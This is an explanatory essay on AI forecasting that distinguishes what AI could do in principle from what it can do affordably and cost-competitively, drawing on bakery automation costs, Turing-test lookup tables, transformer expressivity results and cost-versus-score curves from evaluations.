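# What AI Could Do at Any Price and What It Can Do Cheaply: A Distinction in AI Forecasting

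## Four things "AI can do it" may mean

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will reach a given level of ability and what will follow. Governments, companies and researchers use such forecasts when they argue about jobs, regulation and the dangers of advanced systems. Many of the forecasts rest on statements of the form "AI can do X", which people use to make quite different claims. Some mean that a system could do X if cost were no limit. Others mean that a system does X for no more than a person or a simpler machine would cost. An argument that moves from the first, weaker claim to the second needs premises about cost, which are easy to leave out.

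### A camera in a bakery

Bakers check their ingredients for spoilage. A camera and an image-recognition model could do the same. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) imagine a small bakery considering such a system, with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. US labour data imply that checking food quality makes up about 6% of a baker's duties, so automating the whole check would save 5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year.

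The researchers estimate that a full production system would cost $1,765,000 in engineering at the start and $242,840 a year in maintenance. They estimate that a bare-bones version, which assumes free data, free computing and a small engineering team, would cost $165,000 at the start and $122,840 a year in maintenance. Maintaining even the bare-bones version would cost more than eight times what the bakery would save.

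Two people may disagree about whether AI can check the flour and both be right, because "can" has at least four meanings here.

| Reading | What the speaker claims |
|---|---|
| In-principle capability | Some setting of the system, with unlimited compute, data and retries, would do the task. |
| Learnable capability | A known training method would find such a setting with data and compute that people could obtain. |
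| Affordable capability | At least one actor can and would pay for the system to do the task. |
| Cost-competitive capability | The system does the task to the required standard for no more than the cheapest alternative, human or machine. |

A "setting" is one assignment of values to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. "Compute" is shorthand for computing resources, from chips to data centres. Each row of the table adds a condition, so a system can meet the conditions in one row but not those in the next.

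Multiplication is an example of a skill that was possible in principle but that a standard method could not teach. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes training a transformer to produce the digits of a product. With standard fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), the model learned the digits near the two ends of an eight-digit answer but never the four in the middle. A larger model got stuck in the same way. With an extra training signal, the model learned the middle digits too. This shows that some setting of the model's parameters could multiply all along, but standard fine-tuning did not find it. Learnable capability therefore depends on the training methods people know, and one new method can extend it.

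A skill can also be learnable but not worth paying for. In the formula that Svanberg and colleagues use for systems like the bakery's, the error rate falls as the number of training examples raised to the power −0.12. Halving the error rate takes about 2^(1/0.12), or roughly 320, times as many examples. Suppose that a thousand labelled photographs give a passable flour checker. Halving its errors would take some 320,000 photographs, and halving them again would take about a hundred million. People could collect that many, but it is hard to think of anyone who would do so to catch a few more bags of bad flour.

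Someone might pay for the bare-bones camera even though the bakers can do the same check for far less. A camera maker, for example, could fund one installation as a showpiece and book the cost as advertising. That would make the skill affordable as the table defines it, since one willing payer is enough. Other bakeries would still have no reason to buy the camera.

### Why competitiveness can change while the AI stays the same

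In-principle capability is a fact about the system alone. Cost-competitive capability is a comparison, and the other side of the comparison moves.

The first factor is wages. The usual way to compare a one-time cost with a yearly saving is amortisation, which spreads the cost over all the later use it makes possible. Svanberg and colleagues assume that a vision system lasts five years. If the cost is spread evenly and interest is ignored, the $165,000 bare-bones version costs $33,000 a year, or $155,840 with maintenance. For the five-person bakery to break even, each baker would have to earn about $520,000 a year.

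The other way to break even is to share one system among several bakeries. Eleven bakeries of the same size would together save $158,400 a year, slightly more than the system costs, if it could serve them all without extra work. The researchers call the break-even point the minimum viable scale, above which the machine is cheaper than human labour. A camera system that is too expensive for one bakery can therefore be worthwhile for a chain of eleven, with no change to its parameters or accuracy.

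The required standard matters just as much. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that good accuracy may come fairly cheaply while near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more. A bakery that accepts the occasional bad bag of flour, or keeps a baker to check the doubtful ones, faces a very different price from one that accepts no mistakes. Two people who disagree about whether AI "can" check flour may have different standards in mind.

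Finally, the cheapest alternative may be another AI system rather than a person. Li and colleagues note that firms increasingly start from ready-made general models, which already do some tasks well enough without further training. After the chain of eleven bakeries has installed its camera system, another company might offer to check photographs of flour for half the price. The camera system would still be cheaper than the bakers, but it would no longer be cost-competitive.

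### What goes into the price

People usually leave out the price when they talk about what a model can do. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", given certain background conditions. They identify the model by its parameters and architecture, and observe that people rarely tie a claim about what a model can do to the particular chips that run it. This is a sensible way to talk about ability, but parameters alone don't determine the price per task, which also depends on the chips, the number of attempts and the amount of output.

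Training compute is the computation a developer uses to make a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters in response to data. Inference compute is the computation used each time the finished model produces an output. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a paper on pricing and trading AI usage, treats training as a one-time fixed cost and inference as a running cost, and gives an estimate of over $100 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4. As with the camera, the fixed cost per use falls as use grows: $100 million adds $100 to the cost of each answer if the model produces a million answers, and one cent if it produces ten billion.

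Providers usually charge for inference by the token, counting both the tokens that go in and the tokens that come out. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of a word. A language model takes in a list of tokens and gives a score to every token that might come next. Software around the model picks one, adds it to the list and runs the model again. The number of tokens used for a task can vary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes inference-time scaling, in which a system gets extra computation while it works on a problem, for example to write out intermediate steps, which lets it solve harder problems. The same model may fail a problem with little computation and solve it with a lot.

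Token bills grow quickly with agents. An AI agent, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it, makes plans towards a goal, carries out tasks of many steps and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or using the web, with little or no human oversight. Every step uses tokens. A commenter on *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, worked out a bill for 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model from the company Anthropic. Each copy produces 70 tokens a second and runs a quarter of the time, at $15 per million output tokens:

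50 × 70 × ¼ × 31,536,000 seconds × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $414,000 a year.

The commenter rounded this to $400,000, called it comparable to salaries at AI companies, and left out input tokens, which cost less. At that price, an AI company could afford such a team. Whether the team would be cost-competitive depends on how much usable work comes out of those 28 billion tokens, which the price per token doesn't measure.

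### Time horizons count human hours

Forecasters often describe the ability of AI agents by a time horizon, a length of task measured by how long it takes a human. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports time horizons for many leading public models in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its test set has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For some tasks it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks. It then gives each task to an AI agent six times and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a human. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.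 METR also publishes an 80% version.

A two-hour horizon means that the agent has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours. The agent itself usually needs less time, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance is an average across tasks, and an agent may be reliable on some and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

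The professionals in METR's human baseline start each task without prior knowledge of the project, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster. METR also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

The horizon calculation includes neither the agent's bill nor the human's wage. METR caps the tokens and time for each attempt, so a horizon is evidence of what a model does within a budget that METR was willing to fund. This is close to affordable capability, but it doesn't establish cost-competitiveness. A measure that includes money has to plot performance against spending, as a score curve does.

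### Two faulty inferences

Some forecasters include cost in their definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most of the mental work that people do, and in some versions the physical work as well. The LessWrong essay counts a system as AGI only if it can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, also require AI to cost no more than human labor, which they set at $25 an hour. They state that "expensive superhuman AGI" would not qualify, so a machine could outperform every human expert and still not count if it cost too much.

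Where writers do not draw this line, two mistakes become easy to make, and they run in opposite directions.

One mistake is to infer that because a thing is possible, it will happen soon and everywhere. A laboratory demonstrates a skill, or someone describes a training method that would produce it, and the forecaster assumes the skill will spread through the economy as fast as the research moves. But somebody has to pay, as the bakery example shows, and the skill will spread only if it costs less than the alternative in most of the places where people now do the work. Svanberg and colleagues found that, at the costs of the time, US firms would gain from automating tasks that account for only 23% of the wages they pay for work that computer vision might do. Under the bare-bones assumptions, the share rose to 49%. Li and colleagues, using a newer model in which a firm may also automate part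 of a task, put the share at about 11% when each firm builds its own system, and much higher when one system serves the whole economy. These estimates cover one branch of AI and depend on many assumptions about cost, but they make it hard to treat "a machine could do this" as a forecast of what firms will buy.

It is also a mistake to conclude that something is impossible, or not worth worrying about, because it costs too much now. Whether the price is too high depends on more than the system itself, and ten more bakeries were enough to turn the camera from a waste of money into a saving. Some acts also matter even if they happen only once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders rely heavily on cost in arguing for a low estimate, but they consider it irrelevant for a catastrophe that a superintelligent system would need to cause only once, such as designing a weapon that kills everyone. A buyer with enough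 money and a strong enough motive does not need the machine to be cheaper than a person, and if no person can do the task, there is no human price to compare.

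## What arguments from possibility establish

Several well-known arguments show that some machine could, in principle, do anything a person can do with words. Most are sound as arguments about possibility. But each leaves some resource unlimited, such as memory, network size, running time or the effort of finding the right program, so a forecaster who uses the conclusion has to ask how much of that resource would be needed.

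### A table of every conversation

In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that would pass an hour-long test by looking up its replies. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine searches the list for conversations that open with it, picks one at random and types the second line. After the judge answers, the machine searches for conversations that open with those three lines, and it continues this way until the hour is up.

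Block thought such a machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster", since its programmers had worked out every reply beforehand. His argument that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour only required the machine to be logically possible.

The lookup table's size is easy to work out for short conversations. Block cites an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense. If the judge uses only those, the table needs just one entry for each possible sequence of them, because the machine's replies follow from what the judge has typed so far, as McDermott (2013) points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*.

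| Sentences from the judge | Entries | Storage, at 100 bytes an entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^15 | 5,000 hard drives of 20 terabytes |
| 2 | 10^30 | About 600 million such drives for every person alive |
| 4 | 10^60 | More entries than there are atoms in the Earth |
| 6 | 10^90 | More entries than there are atoms in the observable universe |

Someone also has to write the replies. If all eight billion people each wrote one a minute without sleeping, they would finish the one-sentence table in about 87 days, but the two-sentence table would take them about 17,000 times the age of the universe.

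McDermott assumes the judge can use up to 500 characters a turn, mostly drawn from the 10,000 most common words. That gives about 3.3 × 10^367 possible messages per turn, so a table covering fifty turns needs roughly 10^18,350 entries. (McDermott prints 10^17,500, but the error makes no practical difference.) Block hoped that programming tricks might shrink the table enough to make some version physically possible. McDermott replies that nobody has proposed a way to shrink it much without doing serious AI research, so the need for memory would be replaced by the need to find a better program.

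People have since found much better programs. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports that judges could not reliably tell GPT-4.5 or Llama 3.1 405B from a person when researchers instructed the model to adopt a humanlike persona. The judges took ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for the human in only 23% of its rounds, so they were not just guessing. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish, a language with far less training text. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) calls the claims of a pass premature. It reports a test of GPT-4 that followed Turing's instructions more closely, in which only one participant took the model for the human.

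Whichever result one prefers, the table needs far more storage than a language model. The 405 billion parameters of the Llama model take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so they fit easily on one of those hard drives. The model can hold long conversations, while a table that fills 5,000 drives covers only one reply.

### Possible and efficient

The size of the table is more than an engineering detail. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) argues that gaps of this sort are large enough to be differences in kind. He compares them to the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

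Complexity theory, the field Aaronson draws on, studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, n. Theorists call a method efficient if the resources it needs grow polynomially, meaning as a fixed power of n such as n², and inefficient if they grow exponentially, like 2^n. Aaronson's example is a search for a mathematical proof of up to n symbols. A computer could try all 2^n strings of bits, but for n = 1,000 the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before it finished.

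The lookup table also grows exponentially. Each further sentence from the judge multiplies its size by 10^15, so even if the price of storage halved every two years, the owner would have to wait about a century to afford one more sentence. If a method's cost grows with the square of the conversation's length, doubling the length only quadruples the cost.

Aaronson concedes that the line between efficient and inefficient methods is rough. A method that took 1.00000001^n steps would count as inefficient, yet it would be faster than one that took n^10,000 steps on any problem of practical size. He defends the line because it has matched practice well, and because smaller gaps depend too much on the technology of the day. But those smaller gaps matter a great deal to a buyer. The bakery's camera lost to the bakers on cost by a factor of about eight, which complexity theory would ignore. The theory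 can identify a capability that exists only in principle, but it cannot show that an efficient system is cheap enough to buy.

### Networks that can represent anything

A second family of arguments starts from neural networks. Under the classical universal approximation theorem, a network with a single hidden layer can match any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as one likes if the layer is wide enough (summarised in *Transformers Are Universally Consistent*, 2025). *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli et al., 2019) proves a similar result for transformers that receive information about each token's position. For any continuous function that turns one sequence into another, over a bounded range of inputs, some transformer comes as close as one likes.

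The proof resembles Block's machine because it builds a lookup table inside a network. *An EM Approach to Non-autoregressive Conditional Sequence Generation* (2020) describes the first step, which replaces the smooth target function with one that is constant on each of many small cells. *Sampled Transformer for Point Sets* (2023) describes a later step, in which the network gives each distinct sequence its own identifying values and then maps those values to the desired output.

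If an input has ten tokens, each token is described by ten numbers, and the range of each number is cut into ten parts, the grid has 10^100 cells. Real language models use far more than ten numbers per token. A much smaller network may still be enough if the function has some regularity, and language evidently has a lot. But the evidence for that comes from training networks and looking at the results. The theorem would also hold for a function with no regularity, and it gives no method for finding the right parameters.

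### Thinking in steps, at a price per step

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape and, given enough time, can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, proved that transformers can imitate every Turing machine. Their proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have unlimited precision, whereas real chips store each number in a fixed number of bits. It also assumes "hard" attention, in which the network looks back only at the best-matching earlier positions, and allows any number of steps before an answer. They add that Turing completeness "does not ensure the ability to actually learn algorithms in practice".

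*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the length of its chain of thought, the intermediate tokens it writes before it answers. Without a chain of thought, a transformer can solve only a fairly small class of problems. Under standard but unproved conjectures, it cannot in general determine whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets. Adding a number of tokens that grows as the logarithm of the input's length helps little. With a number proportional to the input's length, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a simple device, such as a turnstile, that moves between a fixed set of states. With a number polynomial in the input's length, it can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

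The tokens help because they serve as memory. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that they record the simulated machine's state and what it has written on its tape. The model finds its place on the tape by adding up all the earlier movements. Tokens can also substitute for layers. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that a model of fixed depth can use a chain of thought to solve step-by-step problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

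So the question of whether a transformer can solve a problem becomes a question of how much the solution costs. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can solve the one-way-street problem with a number of tokens that grows as the square of the input's length. A map of 10,000 symbols would take around 100 million tokens, ignoring constant factors. At $15 per million tokens, the price in the earlier example of 50 AI agents, the answer would cost $1,500. A textbook program finds the route on a laptop in a fraction of a second. Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is "likely intractable in practice". Their positive results also rely on idealised attention and a small change to the standard design.

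### An ideal agent that nobody can run

The most ambitious possibility argument describes a perfect learner. Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) combined decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) calls the resulting agent AIXI. The agent considers every computer program that might be generating its surroundings and gives shorter programs more weight. It discards each program that contradicts what it has seen, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the programs that remain.

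Hutter argues that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent than AIXI, but no computer can run it, which Hutter calls its major drawback. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". Hutter also designed a version that computers could run in principle, which considers only programs up to length l and runs each for at most t steps. It needs on the order of t × 2^l steps. If l is 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text, that is roughly t × 10^301 steps.

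Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, has the same weakness. It runs all possible programs side by side, giving more time to the shorter ones, until one produces a solution that passes a check. Its running time is within a constant factor of that of the fastest program for the problem, but the constant roughly doubles with each bit of that program's length. For a 1,000-bit program, it is again about 10^301.

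### The perfect predictor

Language models are first trained to predict the next token of existing text. Some people conclude that a perfect predictor would need every skill that went into the text. It would have to predict strong players' moves to continue a record of a chess game, and follow the mathematics to continue a proof.

If "perfect" is meant strictly, the argument understates the case, because perfect prediction would take skills that no author has. Suppose a writer multiplies 43 by 37 and types "1591 = 43 × 37". A predictor that has seen "1591 =" has to find the factors, which is harder than multiplying them. If the factors were two primes of 300 digits each, a computer could multiply them in an instant, but no published method would let today's machines find them in a human lifetime.

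But training never gets that far. It lowers the loss, a measure of prediction error averaged over all the text, and a rare skill barely affects that average. Suppose one token in a million depends on multiplication, and a model that can't multiply does 10 bits worse on that token, about the penalty for guessing a three-digit number. This raises its average loss by 0.00001 bits per token. A developer may have to spend a great deal on training before such a small difference matters more than the many other things the model could still learn.

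Text also leaves out much of the work behind it. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 LessWrong exchange with Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen observes that mathematicians publish their results but hardly ever write down their false starts and discarded ideas. A model might have to reconstruct that hidden process to predict proofs perfectly, but it can predict them well by learning what finished proofs look like.

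### From "can represent" to "will have"

Forecasters sometimes combine these arguments to conclude that larger transformers will have skill X, because transformers can represent X and training lowers the loss. Getting from that conclusion to a system that people use requires at least six premises.

1. Some transformer, of some size, does X.
2. People could build and run a transformer of that size.
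3. At the loss that training can reach, models with X predict better than models without it.
4. The training method finds a setting with X and does not get stuck on another.
5. People can obtain the data and compute that this takes.
6. The finished model does X at a price that somebody will pay.

The theorems establish only that such a transformer exists. Building it, training it, obtaining the data and running it all cost money. Training may also fail to find the skill, even with a small network and a clear training signal. The transformer that learned only the outer digits of a product is an example, since a setting of its weights that could multiply would have had a lower loss. Aaronson reports a more general version of this worry from the mathematician Gil Kalai, who suggested that an efficient program for passing the Turing test might exist even though finding it would take exponential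 resources.

None of this makes it unlikely that larger models will gain a given skill. Larger models with more training have gained one skill after another, and that record is good evidence. But a forecaster who relies on it is extrapolating a trend, and needs to show, without help from the theorems, that the trend covers that skill and will continue at an affordable cost.

### When "cannot" means "too expensive"

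Claims that language models cannot reach general intelligence should be treated the same way. Some rest on real impossibility proofs that apply only to a restricted system. In the exchange with Tsvi, Abram remarks that even a transformer many times the size of a human brain could not match brackets beyond some depth, whereas people can keep going with effort. The comparison is a little unfair because people keep going by taking more time, which a transformer can also do if it is allowed to write intermediate tokens. The question is then how many tokens it needs.

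Other claims concern inefficiency from the start. Critics say that language models need far more text than a child does, or that they cope badly with problems unlike those in their training data. Both complaints can be true without showing that no amount of training would be enough. Aaronson argues that someone who rejects AI in principle must either say that even a machine that passed every test would lack a mind, or conjecture that such a machine would need astronomical resources to run or to create. Nobody is likely to prove the conjecture soon, because mathematicians have yet to prove even that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved efficiently.

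A critic who says AI "cannot" do a task, meaning that it would take too many resources, should say how many. If the resources needed grow exponentially, "cannot" is fair, even though a lookup table could do the task in principle. If a model needs a few hundred times as much data as a person, "cannot" is too strong, since better methods may close that gap. But such a gap can still hold a technology back for decades, and citing a universality theorem doesn't close it.

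### Do current designs suffice?

Tsvi and Abram disagreed about this, and neither relied on possibility alone. Abram first put the chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by about 2030 at roughly 50%, then lowered it to closer to 30%. Tsvi gave the leading companies' existing line of work less than a 4% chance of producing AGI by then.

Tsvi argues that general intelligence probably needs several ideas that nobody has had yet. He notes that adding horses made carriages more powerful, but no number of horses will pull a skyscraper. He anticipates the objection that a big enough network must contain a circuit with the missing ideas, and replies that actual training is not a search through "literally all circuits of size k". Similarly, he argues that knowing an AGI will be a computer program leaves almost everything about it undecided.

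Abram accepts that training must be able to reach the right ideas and must favour them. He is more hopeful because developers have changed their methods when the old ones were no longer enough. Models that only predict text can at best match what people write. Training on human ratings raises that limit to what people can recognise as good, and training on problems with checkable answers raises it to whatever a test can measure. When a method fails, developers can try again as often as they like. Abram also expects AI to speed up this research, even if AI only combines existing ideas.

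Abram and Tsvi agreed that their disagreement was about whether the designs and training data of the next few years contain enough of what matters. They read the evidence differently, as their argument over the BabyLM Challenge shows. In this competition, researchers train language models on about as much text as a person encounters, and transformers have reached roughly the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Abram takes this as a sign that the need for huge amounts of data is not fundamental. Tsvi objects that GPT-2 is far worse than modern models. The result refutes the claim that transformers cannot learn language from the amount of text a person encounters, but it leaves open whether they could match a leading model with so little data.

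Tsvi and Abram each also named results that would count against their views. Tsvi predicted that for the next few years language models would probably not do insightful science on their own, match 2025 models with 300 times less training data, or come up with many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own. The last test requires new concepts, so proving a famous conjecture would not by itself meet it. Abram expects growth in spending on computing to slow by about 2030, and would count a lack of dramatic results by then as evidence against deep learning, the use of large neural networks that all these models depend on.

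A commenter who shared Tsvi's doubts chose a threshold that is easier to check, a time horizon of more than 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks. The best models seem to have reached that range since then, because METR warns that its tasks can't measure horizons above 16 hours.

### What possibility proofs are good for

A proof that something is possible can refute a claim that it is impossible. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that computers cannot simulate mathematicians, because mathematicians can see truths that no computer following fixed rules could reach. Aaronson replies that people decide that someone is conscious after a finite exchange, for which he generously allows 10^20 bits. A finite lookup table could hold every such exchange, so no theorem about what computers can compute rules out a machine that passes this test. Penrose could still maintain that every such machine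 would be astronomically large, but that is a claim about the resources needed, and a compact program that passes is evidence against it.

The proofs can also show where a limit comes from. Merrill and Sabharwal's results show that transformers fail at some problems because they answer immediately, without intermediate steps, which gives developers a reason to use computation on those steps.

Arguments from possibility don't help predict when a capability will arrive. The universal approximation theorem dates from 1989, when neural networks could barely read handwritten postcodes. A forecaster relying on it would have had as much reason to expect conversational machines in 1990 as in 2025.

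## Measuring capability as a function of money spent

To predict when a capability will matter, a forecaster needs to know how much performance each sum of money buys. A score curve plots an AI agent's results on one or more tasks against spending, and a second curve does the same for people. Most published test results give only one point on the agent's curve, at a budget the tester chose.

### One pair of curves

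Suppose a software firm has 100 faults in its programs and can pay either an AI agent or a programmer to fix them. The score is the percentage of faults fixed, and x is the number of dollars spent on each fault. Let the two invented curves be

agent: A(x) = 60x ÷ (x + 20)

programmer: H(x) = 100x ÷ (x + 100)

The agent starts quickly but cannot fix 40 of the faults at any price, while the programmer is slower but would eventually fix nearly every fault.

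| Spent per fault | Agent fixes | Programmer fixes |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 12% | 5% |
| $20 | 30% | 17% |
| $100 | 50% | 50% |
| $400 | 57% | 80% |

The most common measure is the score at a fixed level of spending, A(x) for one chosen x. If a tester reports the score at only one budget, the choice of budget can determine whether the agent or the programmer appears better. At $20 the agent scores 30% and the programmer 17%, but at $400 the agent scores 57% and the programmer 80%.

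Another approach is to raise the budget until the score stops improving and report the score at the plateau. The agent's curve levels off at 60%. In practice a tester might stop at $400, since doubling that budget adds only 1.4 points, and report 57%. This is a fair answer to someone who says the agent can't do the work at all. But it leaves out the price, so a new agent that reached 57% for $4 would look no better. A curve can also flatten because the tester limited the number of steps or the time, in which case the plateau reflects those limits and not the agent's ability.

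A buyer may prefer to choose a target score and ask what it costs to reach. Fixing 40% of the faults costs $40 per fault with the agent and $67 with the programmer, a cost ratio of 0.6. The ratio rises to 1 for a target of 50% and to about 1.5 for 54%, where the agent needs $180 and the programmer $117. Above 60% there is no ratio, because the agent can't reach those scores at any price. Because the ratio varies so much with the target, it is of little use when quoted without one.

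*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) combines price and reliability in one number, the expected cost of a success. If each attempt costs C and succeeds independently with probability R, a success takes 1/R attempts on average, so the cost-of-pass is C ÷ R. At $20 per attempt and a 30% success rate, the agent's cost-of-pass is $20 ÷ 0.30 = $67, compared with $120 for the programmer.

The $67 average is misleading if the faults differ in difficulty. Suppose a $20 attempt by the agent fixes each of the 60 easier faults half the time and never fixes the other 40. The cost-of-pass is then $40 for each easier fault and infinite for each of the rest, so no fault costs $67. Erol and colleagues avoid this by calculating the cost-of-pass separately for each problem. They also count a human expert as an option, and call the cost of the cheapest option the frontier cost-of-pass. If a programmer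 can fix any of the faults for $200, the average is 0.6 × $40 + 0.4 × $200 = $104 per fault. The firm would have to know in advance which faults to give to the programmer to achieve that average.

The last measure is the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which the agent matches or beats a person given the same money. Here it is $100, where the curves cross. It depends heavily on the human curve, which is usually harder to measure. If the programmer needed 20% more money to reach each score, the horizon would rise to $130, and if the programmer needed 20% less, it would fall to $70. If an agent is ahead at every budget, the curves never cross and the measure can't be used.

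The firm should spend less on the agent than the horizon of $100, at which the agent saves nothing because the programmer would do as well for the same money. The saving is largest, at about $27 per fault, when the firm spends $37 on the agent and gets results for which the programmer would need about $63.

### What larger token budgets bought

Real score curves are expensive to produce because the runs at the high end cost so much. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) produced them for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They measured spending in tokens. Their main experiment tested six models, released by OpenAI and Anthropic between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Earlier data from two cybersecurity benchmarks brought the totals to seven benchmarks and 12 models.

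In the main experiment, each model attempted every task ten times. In five runs the researchers told it whether each answer was correct, and in the other five they told it only that the answer had been saved. Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and the model could submit up to 999 answers. When its record of the work grew too long, the model wrote a summary and continued from that. The researchers describe these budgets as 10 to 1,000 times the usual defaults, although the largest budgets in published software engineering tests already come close to them.

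The gains below are averages over the six models and both kinds of run. Where published budgets vary, the largest is the baseline for the gain.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
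| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two averages hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The small gains on HealthBench and TerminalBench also have different explanations. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, so spending more barely raised their scores. On TerminalBench, all six were still improving slowly at 10 million tokens, and nobody knows where they would have levelled off.

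Token counts can be converted into a rough cost. Going from one million to ten million tokens on FrontierMath adds at most $135 to a run, at the output price of $15 per million tokens used in the earlier example of 50 agents. That is expensive for a chatbot's answer, though very little to pay for an hour or two of a mathematician's time.

Newer models gained most from the large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues also compared the models on individual tasks from six of the benchmarks. Newer models could solve more of the tasks on all six, solved them more reliably on five, and needed fewer tokens per solution on four. Progress therefore expanded what models could do at all more consistently than it lowered the cost of what older models could already do.

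A test with a small budget can miss most of this progress. Suppose a new agent for the software firm fixes 90x ÷ (x + 30) percent of faults at x dollars per fault. At $5 it fixes 13%, compared with 12% for the old agent, and a tester might conclude that little had changed. At $400 it fixes 84%, compared with 57%. Its expenditure horizon is $600, six times the old agent's.

The low end of the curve still matters because many users will never pay for the high end. A customer with $5 to spend per fault gets almost nothing from the new agent. McFadyen and colleagues make the same point about misuse. Someone assessing a danger needs results at high budgets, which show what a well-funded group could do, and results at low budgets, which show what people with little money could do.

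### Agents against people on the NanoGPT speedrun

The British study doesn't plot human performance against spending, so it can't show at what budget a person would be the better buy. In July 2026, METR tried to find that budget for one kind of work. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which programmers try to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight specified chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 successive records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

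METR first had to estimate the cost of human progress. Two prolific contestants estimated that they had spent about 140 hours on six improvements that together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record from the code, and scaled its estimates up to match what the contestants reported. This gave about 16 hours for each 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. The estimate could be far off, partly because it leaves out the work of outside researchers whose papers inspired some of the records.

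METR then ran six models as agents, starting from the 78th record, a training time of about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 chips for experiments. Training times vary a little by chance, and an agent that tries hundreds of variants will keep some that were just lucky. So METR timed the agents' best programs again, more than 40 times each.

The apparent gains from the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were noise. Their programs were no faster than the one they started from, so their expenditure horizon was $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and about $3,000. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of roughly 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. The contest's maintainer judged that only 50% to 60% of these gains came from changes worth accepting. METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 worth of labour into the contest,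 so the agents' contribution was small by comparison.

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of most of the agents' bills, so a forecaster who priced the agents by their tokens would have missed most of the cost. METR thinks its agents ran experiments wastefully and that a better set-up would be cheaper. But it doubts that the horizons would change much, because the curves rise early and then flatten. An agent stuck at a 1.2% speed-up has a horizon of about 1.2 × $2,500 = $3,000, whether it spent $500 or $2,500 getting there.

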